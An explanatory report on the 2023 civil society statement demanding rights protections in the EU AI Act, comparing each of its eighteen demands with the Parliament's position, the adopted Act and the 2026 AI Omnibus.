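# "The AI Act must protect people's rights": the July 2023 civil society statement and what became of its demands

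## What the statement demanded, and what was on the negotiating table

On 12 July 2023 a coalition of civil society organisations published "The AI Act must protect people's rights", a statement to the three institutions then negotiating the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. These were the European Parliament, the Council of the EU (which represents member state governments) and the European Commission. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, coordinated the statement. The statement contains eighteen demands: eight on accountability and redress, eight on state surveillance and two on loopholes.

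Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues* lists thirteen organisations that drafted the text: EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty International, Bits of Freedom, Electronic Frontier Norway, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials, the Hermes Center, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the Panoptykon Foundation and PICUM, which works for undocumented migrants. The other signatories came from well outside the digital rights world and included the Greek Forum of Refugees, the European Network Against Racism, the European Sex Workers Rights Alliance, the homelessness federation FEANTSA and ILGA-Europe, along with groups from Canada, Paraguay, Liberia and Nepal.

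The list has 150 entries, so Human Rights Watch's *EU Trilogues* (2023) refers to joining "149 other" organisations. The true number is slightly lower because ECNL is listed as both a drafter and a signatory, and the German association D64 is listed twice in a row. Two neighbouring entries for Data Privacy Brasil may also be the same organisation.

The coalition argued that, without strong regulation, companies and governments would keep using AI in ways that worsen mass surveillance, discrimination, unaccountable public decisions and the concentration of power in large technology companies. The introduction also mentions environmental damage, though none of the eighteen demands addresses it.

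### The law and the talks

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and places heavier duties on riskier ones. It bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character. The next category, high-risk systems, includes some regulated products, such as medical devices, and safety components of such products. It also includes systems used for sensitive purposes listed in an annex, in areas such as biometrics, education, employment, welfare, policing, migration and the courts. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and more before anyone may sell or use them. Some other systems carry only a duty of openness, such as making sure people know they are talking to a chatbot. Most of the rest, such as spam filters, carry few obligations or none.

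The Act's duties fall mainly on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. If a software company sells a program that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and the employer who buys it is the deployer. The Commission's draft said "user" where the Act now says "deployer", and the coalition used both words. Much of its statement concerns people such as these applicants, whom the Parliament's text calls "affected persons".

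For a law like the AI Act, the Commission writes a proposal, and the Parliament and the Council each adopt their own version. Negotiators for the two then trade concessions to agree on a single text in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission taking part. Any deal is provisional until the full Parliament and the Council approve it. The Parliament's amendments were therefore its starting position in the negotiations. Pingen (2023) reported in *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* that Spain had taken over the Council's presidency on 1 July and that the aim was a political agreement by the end of the year.

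The main dates are these:

- April 2021: the Commission published its proposal.
- December 2022: the Council adopted its position.
- 14 June 2023: the Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.
- 12 July 2023: the coalition published its statement.
- 8 December 2023: the negotiators reached a deal.
- 2024: the Parliament and the Council adopted the Act, which entered into force on 1 August.
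- July 2026: an amending law, the AI Omnibus, changed the Act and postponed its high-risk rules.

Accounts differ on whether the talks had begun when the coalition published its statement, though most of the bargaining was still to come. Computer Weekly's *Civil society groups call on EU to put human rights at centre* (2023) gave late July as their expected start. Statewatch's *EU*, a news item from one of the signatories, reported that they "have begun". On 19 June, Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska, who led EDRi's work on AI and biometrics, had already written in Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023) that the talks were under way. The earlier date is more credible because the Parliament's vote had allowed talks to start, and Chander and Jakubowska followed the legislation closely.

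### The eighteen demands

The first heading of the statement calls for a framework of "accountability, transparency, accessibility and redress". Under it the coalition asked for the following:

1. All deployers, public and private, must assess the impact on fundamental rights before each deployment of a high-risk system, publish the assessment, and involve civil society and affected people.
2. All deployers of high-risk systems, and users of any AI system in the public sphere, must register their use in the public EU database beforehand.
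3. Providers based in the EU must meet the same requirements when their systems affect people outside it.
4. Accessibility requirements must apply to all AI systems.
5. People must receive notice, and have a right to seek information, when AI-assisted decisions affect them.
6. People must be able to complain to a national authority if the use of an AI system has violated their rights.
7. People must have a right to representation, and public interest organisations must be able to lodge complaints of their own.
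8. People must have a right to effective remedies for the infringement of their rights.

The second heading concerns surveillance by national security, law enforcement and migration authorities. Several of its demands involve remote biometric identification (RBI), which identifies people at a distance by matching their faces or other bodily features against a database, or biometric categorisation, which sorts people into groups by such features.

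9. A full ban on RBI in publicly accessible spaces, on live and on recorded footage, for everyone and without exception.
10. A ban on all predictive and profiling systems in law enforcement and criminal justice, whether they target individuals, groups or places.
11. Bans in migration on individual risk assessments and profiles that draw on personal and sensitive data, and on predictive systems that serve to stop or curtail migration.
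12. A ban on biometric categorisation by sensitive or protected attributes, and on all biometric categorisation and automated behaviour detection in publicly accessible spaces.
13. A ban on systems that infer people's emotions and mental states.
14. Rejection of the Council's blanket exemption for national security.
15. Removal of the exceptions that the Council had introduced for law enforcement and migration control.
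16. Public transparency about high-risk AI in policing and migration, with no exemption from registration.

The last two come under the heading "Push back on Big Tech lobbying":

17. Removal of the "additional layer" in Article 6, the article that decides which systems are high-risk, and a return to the Commission's original rule.
18. Clear obligations for providers of general-purpose AI systems, so that smaller providers and users do not bear burdens better suited to the original developers.

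### How the demands compared with the Parliament's position

The statement asked the negotiators to keep the bans that the Parliament had voted for a month earlier, but it also asked for more. Human Rights Watch's phrase was "maintain and enhance". The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) sets the Commission's wording beside each amendment, which makes it possible to compare each demand with both. By that comparison, the statement defended the text the Parliament had adopted in six demands, went further in eleven, and asked the negotiators to undo part of that text in one. The eleven include all the demands that did two of these things at once.

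Three of the six demands were aimed at the Council or at changes it favoured. The Parliament had not added a national security exemption to the article on the law's scope or adopted the Council's exceptions for police and migration authorities. It also wanted public authorities, including the police, to register their use of high-risk systems in a public database. The Commission's draft had required database entries to include electronic instructions for use, except for police and migration systems. The Parliament removed that exemption by dropping the requirement for every system.

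The Parliament added a right to complain, which the Commission had not proposed. Its new chapter on remedies let any person or group complain to a national authority if they believed that an AI system relating to them broke the law. They could go to court if the authority did not handle the complaint or gave them no news of it for three months. This also broadly met the demand for effective remedies, though less closely, because the new court action was against the authority and not the company or agency that had used the system. The Parliament had also written duties for providers of foundation models, its term for models that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. For general-purpose AI, the coalition had asked only for a "clear set of obligations" of this sort.

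On surveillance, the coalition mostly wanted the European Parliament's bans without their limits. The Parliament had banned live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces altogether, removing the three exceptions in the Commission's draft for victims of crime, imminent threats and suspects in serious cases. The coalition also wanted to remove the Parliament's exception for recorded footage, which let police run a search if they had judicial authorisation and the search was strictly necessary in connection with a specific serious crime that had already taken place.

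The Parliament's other bans were also narrower than the coalition wanted. The coalition asked for a ban on "all forms" of predictive and profiling systems, including those that target locations. The Parliament banned predictions of offending based on profiling a person or group, but it left profiling during criminal investigations, and the mining of large data sets for hidden links between people, on the high-risk list, which would allow them under conditions. It banned emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education, while the coalition wanted it banned everywhere. The two agreed on banning biometric categorisation by sensitive attributes, apart from a narrow exception for therapy, but the Parliament had not banned other categorisation or behaviour detection in public spaces.

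The statement and the Parliament were furthest apart on migration. The Parliament kept risk assessments of people entering the EU on the high-risk list and added systems that forecast migration trends, but banned neither. On the day of the vote, Caterina Rodelli, an analyst at one of the drafting organisations, complained of "a thick line between the haves and the have nots" in Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023). The demands for these bans also had a practical weakness, because trilogue negotiators bargain between two adopted positions and neither position included them.

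Six demands on accountability also went beyond the Parliament's text, mainly by covering more systems or more organisations:

| Subject | What the coalition wanted | What the Parliament had adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | All deployers of high-risk systems, before each deployment, with publication | Deployers of systems in the listed areas except critical infrastructure, before first use; only public authorities and "gatekeepers" (the largest online platforms) publish a summary |
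| Registration of use | All deployers of high-risk systems, and all AI in the public sphere | Public authorities and gatekeepers, for high-risk systems only; voluntary for others |
| Systems that affect people outside the EU | The same requirements as inside the EU | A rule against exporting banned systems |
| Accessibility | All AI systems | High-risk systems |
| Notice and information | All AI-assisted decisions | Decisions that involve high-risk systems |
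| Complaints | Affected people and, independently, public interest organisations | Affected people and groups of people |

In two of these rows, the coalition repeated demands that the Parliament had just rejected. Chander and Jakubowska reported in Social Europe that members had voted against letting public interest organisations file complaints and against extending the right to an explanation from high-risk AI systems to all AI systems. Human Rights Watch slightly overstated the demand on impact assessments, describing it as covering a system's development as well as the period before deployment, whereas the statement mentions only deployment.

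The remaining demand concerned Article 6. Under the Commission's draft, every system in a listed area was high-risk. The Council and the Parliament had each added a further test that could exempt a listed system, and the coalition wanted that test removed. The statement blames lobbying for the test without saying which institution wrote it, although it names the Council twice elsewhere. But the word it quotes, "significant", comes from the Parliament's version, under which a listed system would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm. Before the June vote, Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at Access Now, had told Computer Weekly that the Council's version was dangerous and that the Parliament's was "something much worse".

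How each demand fared depends on what the adopted law is compared with. Comparing its wording with the demand itself shows whether the demand was met, partly met or not met. A comparison with the Parliament's position of June 2023 shows whether the negotiators kept or gave up something that elected members had already voted for. The two results can differ widely. Even if the Council had accepted the Parliament's text word for word, the coalition would have had no migration bans and would have lost on Article 6.

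## Bans on biometric identification, predictive policing and other state surveillance

In autumn 2023, the coalition's letters to the negotiators dealt mainly with police, border and security authorities. In September, 116 organisations signed the statement "Regulate Police Technology". In October, Access Now, EDRi and ten other groups wrote to Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, the Parliament's lead negotiators, before the trilogue of 24 October. Their letter, which appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society organisations urge European Parliament to stand strong on AI Act* (2023), asked them to uphold the protections in the Parliament's position.

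By November the coalition expected to lose much of what it wanted. Its status report, Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues*, said that leaked documents from both the Council and the Parliament pointed to a ban on only live RBI, and only for police. On 29 November a smaller group that included the European Network Against Racism (ENAR) wrote to the Council. Their letter, ENAR's *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023), argued that partial bans were likely to "legitimise rather than limit" abusive surveillance. On this view, a ban with exceptions could be worse than no ban, because the exceptions would give governments a legal basis they had lacked.

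### The governments' case and the final session

Governments made their own case mostly in private. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. Investigate Europe, the team of journalists they were writing for, had obtained the documents.

The ambassadors' main argument was that police needed these tools. In October 2023 Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement", and a month later Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban. In a paper of 24 November, France asked that police still be allowed to search for people by signs of their religious or political views, such as a badge, if those people were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.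 Denmark's ambassador said that any ban "must be proportionate" and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. France also argued that companies might move to places that disregarded fundamental rights.

The resistance came from a large part of the Council, although the article's headline singles out France. The minutes show France pressing hard, especially on national security, where eight other governments backed it. Six governments also joined France in asking for a longer list of crimes that would justify live remote biometric identification.

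The last trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, a first session of 22 hours produced a provisional agreement on foundation models, but the bans and police use of RBI were still open on Friday. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators had started on the bans only at 6am, when everyone was exhausted from a night of talks. In an open letter published that Friday, Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023), 70 groups and 34 experts wrote that no deal could be worth "legitimising digital tools of oppression". The negotiators reached a deal just before midnight, after more than 36 hours of talks.

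In *The Member States’ Wish List*, Henning published the text that the Council had put forward during this trilogue. Citing the news site Euractiv, he reported that Tudorache had supported the Council's demands at least part of the time, while Benifei had opposed them. The Parliament had already shown some willingness to make concessions. Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook’s law enforcement section* describes a compromise paper in which both men accepted exceptions for finding victims and suspects in certain major crimes.

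Carme Artigas, the Spanish state secretary who presented the deal, said that it had "no loopholes" that undermined fundamental rights. Thierry Breton, the responsible Commissioner, called the rule on remote biometric identification (RBI) "a full ban" with only three exceptions. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions* quotes and disputes both claims. In Amnesty International's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), the coalition reported a more modest defence from some members of the Parliament, who said they had at least secured safeguards for searches of recorded footage. Compared with the Council's text, the Parliament won real concessions on RBI and predictive policing, but almost none on emotion recognition.

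### Remote biometric identification

The coalition wanted a full ban on live and recorded remote biometric identification (RBI) in public, and the Parliament had agreed to this only for live footage. The Council's 2022 position covered much less. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council’s general approach on the AI Act provides for wide-ranging exemptions* explains that it restricted only live RBI by police or their contractors. heise online's *AI Regulation* reported that the governments also wanted to let police and border authorities use the technology on anyone who refused or was unable to identify themselves during a check.

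The adopted rule on live footage is Article 5(1)(h). In the text of the Act that the Council of the EU published, police may not use live RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
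- to find or identify a suspect in one of 16 listed offences, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country.

The 16 offences include terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking, armed robbery, sabotage and "environmental crime", which the Act does not define. The Council's December text listed 19, but the negotiators removed computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods.

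Even for these purposes, police may use live RBI only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and only within set limits of time and place. The force must first complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. It must also register the system in a non-public section of the EU database. A judge or an independent administrative authority must then authorise each use. In an emergency, police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. Police must notify two regulators of every use. They may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based on a match alone.

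Some of these conditions are stricter than the Council's text, which gave police 48 hours to request authorisation and let them postpone the impact assessment in an emergency. One is looser, because the Act accepts authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, while the Council's text required a judge.

The Act leaves each country to decide whether police may use live RBI, for which of the three purposes and for which offences. A country that passes no law allowing it keeps a complete ban on police use. This weakens the argument that partial bans legalise what they cover. In May 2024, EDRi's *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* noted that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, and the Act did not change that. But the Act does give any government that wants such a law a ready model with the EU's approval. EDRi planned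 to fight these laws country by country.

The conditions for recorded footage, in Article 26(10), are much weaker. Police need authorisation to search recordings for a particular person suspected or convicted of a crime, but they may request it up to 48 hours late. The article does not list offences, set a minimum sentence or require a national law. Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

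After the deal, the Parliament lost a limit on police searches of recordings. In December 2023 both Henning and EDRi's *EU AI Act* (2023) reported that police would be able to search recordings only for people linked to serious crimes, but the adopted article refers simply to "a criminal offence". The coalition later argued that this sets a lower threshold than existing EU data protection law. Article 26(10) leaves that law in force, so police have to comply with both. The Council's December text would have required only a notice to regulators for searches of recordings, not authorisation, so the members who pointed to their safeguards had some basis for doing so, though not a strong one. These safeguards do not apply yet because the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 (EDRi, 2026).

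Suppose police are looking for a man who robbed a shop at gunpoint and expect him to pass through the main railway station. They want software to compare every face on the station's live cameras with his photograph. Armed robbery is on the list, so they may do this if national law allows it, the possible sentence is long enough and a judge has approved the search for those cameras and those hours. They could not do it if he had stolen a bicycle instead.

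If police run the same comparison on the station's recordings the next day, Article 26(10) applies instead of Article 5. They can wait up to two days to ask the judge for authorisation, and they can search for the bicycle thief too. The Act counts "limited short delays" as live use, so police cannot avoid the stricter rules by waiting a few minutes, but it does not set the delay after which footage counts as recorded.

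If the company that runs the station then uses the same software on its live cameras to spot people it has barred, the ban does not apply, because it covers only law enforcement and work done on its behalf. The company's main obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the use of biometric data. The Parliament's text would have banned this use.

The demand was therefore partly met, and the outcome is well short of the Parliament's position on both live and recorded footage.

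### Predictive policing

The coalition wanted a ban on all predictive and profiling systems, while the Council at first wanted to classify them as high-risk. In its December text, the Council offered a narrow ban that would stop police from putting someone under investigation solely because of a system's prediction, without reasonable suspicion or meaningful human assessment.

Article 5(1)(d) goes further than that offer, because it covers the prediction itself as well as what police do with it. Nobody may sell or use an AI system to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests "solely" on profiling or on the person's character traits. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a system that combines profiling with other information is classed as high-risk and allowed under conditions. The ban also does not cover systems that help a human assess whether someone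 was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective facts linked to the crime.

Maggiore and colleagues write that the Act allows predictive policing as long as a human oversees it. This is too broad, because a prediction based only on a profile is unlawful even if an officer reviews it.

The ban does not cover predictions about groups or places. The Parliament had included predictions about groups, but Article 5(1)(d) mentions only individuals. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list predictions about locations as out of scope. A program that forecasts burglaries street by street and directs patrols is therefore legal under Article 5, and it is not on the high-risk list. The Parliament had kept tools that search large data sets for hidden links between people on that list, but the negotiators removed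 them, as the Council had proposed. This demand, too, was partly met, but the Act bans and regulates less in this area than the Parliament's text did.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The coalition wanted a complete ban on emotion recognition. The Parliament proposed a narrower ban covering four settings, and Article 5(1)(f) keeps only two of them, workplaces and education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. Its wording, including the exception, closely follows the text the Council proposed in December. Police, asylum and border authorities may still use AI lie detectors, which the Act lists as high-risk, where other laws allow them.

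Access Now objected to the safety exception in particular. Companies already sell systems that they say detect aggression, and Access Now reported that these systems label images of Black men as more aggressive than images of white men. A school could present such a system as a safety measure. The demand was partly met, since the ban still covers two settings.

The coalition had asked for a ban on biometric categorisation that covered all "sensitive or protected" attributes. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use individuals' biometric data to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, but it omits gender, age and disability. The Council had wanted to let police sort people by race, religion or political opinion where the attribute was directly linked to a specific crime or threat, but the negotiators dropped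 that wording.

The article adds that the ban does not cover labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data sets "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Maggiore and colleagues take this to mean that police are free to use such systems on anyone. The European Commission describes a much narrower exception for labelling or filtering data sets, "including in the area of law enforcement", which would not let an officer infer a passer-by's religion. The Commission's reading is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

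The second half of the demand, a ban on all biometric categorisation and automated behaviour detection in public spaces, was in neither mandate and is not in the Act. Overall, the demand was partly met.

### Migration

The coalition wanted bans on individual risk assessments and on predictive systems used to stop people from migrating, but the Act contains neither ban. Like the Parliament's text, it classifies systems that assess whether someone entering the EU poses a security, health or irregular migration risk as high-risk.

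The Parliament had added systems that predict migration trends to the high-risk list, but during the trilogues others argued that a system using no personal data did not belong there. The coalition replied that such forecasts could still affect people's access to protection, for example if authorities used them to block a route. The adopted list leaves out these forecasting systems. Amnesty International pointed out that it also leaves out fingerprint scanners and other biometric identification that does not work at a distance. AI systems in the EU's large migration and border databases have until 2030 to comply with the Act.

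This demand was not met. Access Now partly blamed the Parliament, whose own reluctance to ban these systems had left migrants without protection from the start.

### National security and the Council's other exceptions

Under the Council's 2022 position, none of the Act would have applied where a government invoked national security. The Parliament's text had no such exemption. During the trilogues, the Parliament and the Commission proposed a compromise that would only have restated the division of powers between the EU and its member states, but most governments blocked it, according to media reports.

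Article 2(3) exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a public authority or a private company runs them. The Council's December text had limited that exemption to military and defence systems and covered national security in a general clause on the powers of member states. The final wording is more explicit about national security than the Council's text. A source in the Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that "this battle was one of the toughest and we lost it".

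The scope of the exemption is disputed. Maggiore and colleagues write that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on protests. This is less certain because the exemption covers systems used "exclusively" for such purposes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* cites an example from the Commission's guidelines in which a company that sells an RBI system for both policing and national security must comply with the Act. But the coalition objected that there is no clear procedure for checking whether a government's national security claim is genuine.

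The demand was not met, but the exemption may be open to challenge in court. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Investigate Europe that the Court of Justice had held in 2020 and 2022 that private companies doing national security work remain subject to EU law. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expected the Act's exemptions to have little practical effect because national constitutions still apply. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less hopeful, saying that oversight usually starts after the violation and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

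The coalition had also asked the negotiators to remove the Council's other exceptions for police and migration authorities. They removed the one for identity checks. Most of the others survived in some form:

- Normally two people must confirm an RBI match before anyone acts on it, but police, border and asylum authorities can skip this where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.
- Police need not share sensitive operational data when they report risks or serious incidents.
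- The governments had wanted prisons and border control areas not to count as public spaces. The definition in the Act mentions neither, but recital 19, in the preamble, excludes both.

This demand was partly met, mainly because of the change on identity checks.

### Since the bans took effect

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the Commission published guidelines on them two days later. National authorities have been able to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In early 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them, and described enforcement as highly scattered. Ireland, for example, planned to split the work among its central bank, workplace regulator, media regulator and data protection authority.

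The AI Omnibus added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The statement had not called for either ban.

The best-known dispute over the surveillance bans is in Hungary, where parliament changed the law in March 2025 to let police ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway. EDRi, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and other groups argued that this violated Article 5 and called on the Commission to act. Budapest Pride went ahead in June despite a police ban and drew a very large crowd. Police later said they would not pursue participants.

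If the Hungarian system counts as live RBI, the groups' argument is strong. Attending a banned march is not one of the 16 offences, and the penalty is a fine, well below the threshold of four years in prison. But Hungarian police send images to a state forensic institute, which compares them with a database, so the government could argue that this is a search of recorded material. If that argument succeeded, Article 5 would not apply, and the safeguards in Article 26(10) will not take effect until December 2027.

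## Impact assessments, public registration and the right to complain

The Commission's draft contained no fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), did not require deployers to register, and gave people no right to complain or to receive an explanation. The Parliament added all four measures in June 2023, and negotiators weakened them in the trilogues but kept them all.

The European Parliament approved the negotiated text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Three weeks later, the coalition compared the text with its demands in a round-up published by Amnesty International. It took credit for the fundamental rights impact assessment and the registration of deployers, but doubted that either would have much effect in practice.

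### Impact assessments

The coalition had asked for an assessment by every deployer of a high-risk system. Article 27 of the adopted Act covers far fewer deployers:

- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services, such as education, healthcare or housing;
- anyone using AI to judge people's creditworthiness;
- anyone using AI to assess risks or set prices in life and health insurance.

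Before first using the system, these deployers must describe how they will use it, how often and for how long. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them, explain how humans will oversee it, and say what they will do if harm occurs. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act.

The Parliament had wanted almost all deployers of systems in the listed areas to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and its version demanded more of them. Its amendments (European Parliament, 2024) would have required a deployer to verify that its use of the system complied with fundamental rights law and to draw up a detailed plan to reduce the harm. Without such a plan, the deployer would have had to refrain from using the system. The negotiators dropped these requirements from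 the FRIA. Article 27 does not stop a deployer from going ahead after finding a serious risk, but Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the regulator and suspend use if they have reason to think that the system, used as instructed, presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The coalition objected that the FRIA only makes deployers plan for what happens once a risk has materialised.

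The Parliament's text would also have required deployers, except small and medium-sized companies, to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible. Equality bodies, consumer agencies and others would have had six weeks to respond. According to the coalition, negotiators dropped this requirement in the last stages. The Act's preamble now only suggests that deployers could consult such groups.

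Enforcement is another weak point. Article 99, which sets EU-wide maximum fines, lists many of deployers' duties but not the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), so the penalty for skipping one depends largely on national law. ECNL's *Packed with loopholes* (2024) counts weak standards for these assessments among the Act's five main flaws. The demand for assessments was partly met, but the negotiators gave up much of what the Parliament had voted for.

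### Registration and the closed section

The coalition wanted all deployers of high-risk systems to register their use in the public EU database, and anyone using AI in the public sphere to do so whatever the type of system. Article 49 requires registration only of public authorities and those acting on their behalf, when they use high-risk systems. Their entries must include summaries of the FRIA and of any data protection impact assessment, a similar assessment that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. Authorities may not use a system that its provider has not registered.

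The demand for public registration was partly met. Private deployers can choose whether to register. The Parliament would have made registration compulsory for the largest online platforms as well, but the negotiators dropped that requirement. Voluntary registration also limits what the public learns from fundamental rights impact assessments, because the database is the only place where the Act requires a summary to appear. A bank that assesses its credit scoring system must send the results to the regulator, but it does not have to show them to its customers.

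Police, migration, asylum and border authorities must register too, but in a non-public section of the database. Only the Commission and the national authority that supervises these uses, normally the data protection authority, can read it. Article 71 makes the rest of the database public. Entries in the non-public section also omit the provider's description of the data the system uses and how it works, and the FRIA summary from the authority using the system.

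The Parliament's text would have put these entries in the public database. Instead, they are in a closed section that journalists and affected people cannot see. As the round-up noted, the public will not even learn that an authority uses such a system, so the coalition's demand for public transparency about high-risk AI in policing and migration was not met. A regulator can use the closed section to see which authorities use which systems. This would not have been possible under the Commission's draft, which required only providers to register.

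### Notice and explanations

The coalition wanted people to be told about all AI-assisted decisions that affect them and to have a right to seek information. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system in a listed area makes or helps to make decisions about them. For police use, the weaker notice rules of data protection law apply instead.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer if a decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree, and if they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Parliament's version also covered harm to a person's "socio-economic well-being" and required the deployer to explain the input data. The coalition doubted whether people would get meaningful explanations in practice.

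The demand was partly met. The adopted law stays closer to the Parliament's position here than on most other points, because the Parliament had itself limited both rights to high-risk systems.

### Complaints and remedies

Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. This met the coalition's demand for a right to complain, but in a narrower form. The coalition had wanted people to be able to complain that an AI system had violated their rights, whereas Article 85, like the Parliament's text, covers only breaches of the Act.

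The final Act requires much less of the authority after a complaint than the Parliament's version did. The authority must take complaints "into account" and handle them under its own procedures, but it does not have to tell the complainant the outcome. The negotiators also removed the complainant's right to go to court if the authority does not respond within three months.

The demand on complaints by public interest organisations was partly met. The coalition's round-up was too pessimistic in reporting that the Act does not let these organisations complain to national authorities. Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" complain, and an association is a legal person. It does not have to show that the system affected it. The Act goes further here than the Parliament's text, which covered people and groups complaining about a system "relating to" them. The coalition is right, however,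 that affected people have no general right to have an organisation complain on their behalf.

Article 110 adds the AI Act to the list of laws covered by the EU's directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers. They can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice and, where the law allows, to order compensation. The Parliament had proposed this, and it stayed in the final Act. The article could help people when a bank uses a credit scoring system unlawfully. It is unlikely to help against a welfare office or the police, which do not act as businesses when they decide on benefits or investigate crimes.

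The Act did not meet the coalition's demand for a right to effective remedies. It gives individuals no new claim against the company or agency that used an AI system, and it does not even include the right to take regulators to court that the Parliament had proposed. People can still use remedies in other laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination, and the Act's preamble relies on these.

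### Accessibility and exports

The coalition wanted all AI systems to comply with the EU's existing accessibility laws for people with disabilities. Article 16 requires providers to ensure this for high-risk systems, as the Parliament had proposed. For other systems, the Act only requires certain notices to be accessible, such as the one telling people they are talking to a chatbot.

The demand that EU providers follow the same rules abroad was not met. The negotiators dropped even the Parliament's narrower rule against exporting banned systems. A company in the EU may therefore build a system for inferring workers' emotions and sell it to employers outside the EU, although Article 5 prevents the company from selling it within the EU. High-risk systems made for export do not have to meet the Act's safeguards either. The coalition was still objecting to this in June 2026.

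### A welfare office and an employer

Suppose that a city buys software that scores welfare claims for the risk that the claimant is not entitled to the money, and that a private company buys software that ranks job applicants. Both systems are high-risk. Once the rules apply in full, the two deployers will have these duties:

| | The city | The employer |
|---|---|---|
| Assess | A FRIA before first use, with the results sent to the regulator | No FRIA, though the GDPR may require a data protection impact assessment |
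| Publish | An entry in the public database, with a summary of the FRIA | Nothing |
| Notify | Tell claimants that it uses the system | Tell applicants that it uses the system |
| Explain | On request, if the decision has a significant effect | On request, if the decision has a significant effect |

A rejected job applicant has the same right to an explanation as a claimant who loses her benefits, but the public can find out less about the employer's system than about the city's. A journalist can look up the city's system in the database and read how the city judged its risks. The database shows that the employer's software exists and who makes it, but not which companies use it. Under the Parliament's text, the employer would also have had to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), though most employers would not have had to publish it.

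If the city skips its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the claimant or a local charity can complain under Article 85. But she has to rely on other laws if the city followed the Act and still cut her benefits unfairly.

### The AI Omnibus

Few of these duties apply yet. In November 2025, before most of the Act's high-risk rules had taken effect, the Commission proposed amending it as part of a package that also covered data protection law. The European Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May 2026 and adopted the amendments in June as the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules for systems in the listed areas were due to apply.

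It postponed those rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also simplified compliance for mid-sized companies and moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act and into the EU's machinery law.

The Commission justified the delay by pointing to problems with standards, guidance and readiness, and the law's preamble gives similar reasons. The technical standards that would help providers comply were late, and many of the national authorities meant to supervise them had not been set up on time. According to the preamble, the added cost of applying the rules on the original date would have outweighed the benefit, and the changes do not reduce the protection of fundamental rights.

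Nine of the organisations behind the 2023 statement disagreed and asked the Parliament to reject the law. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), they argued that the EU should have dealt with late standards by providing guidance and properly funding the authorities. They also said the Commission had relied on discussions with industry and not made a robust impact assessment. In their view, the delay would teach companies that they could reopen rules they disliked before the rules took effect.

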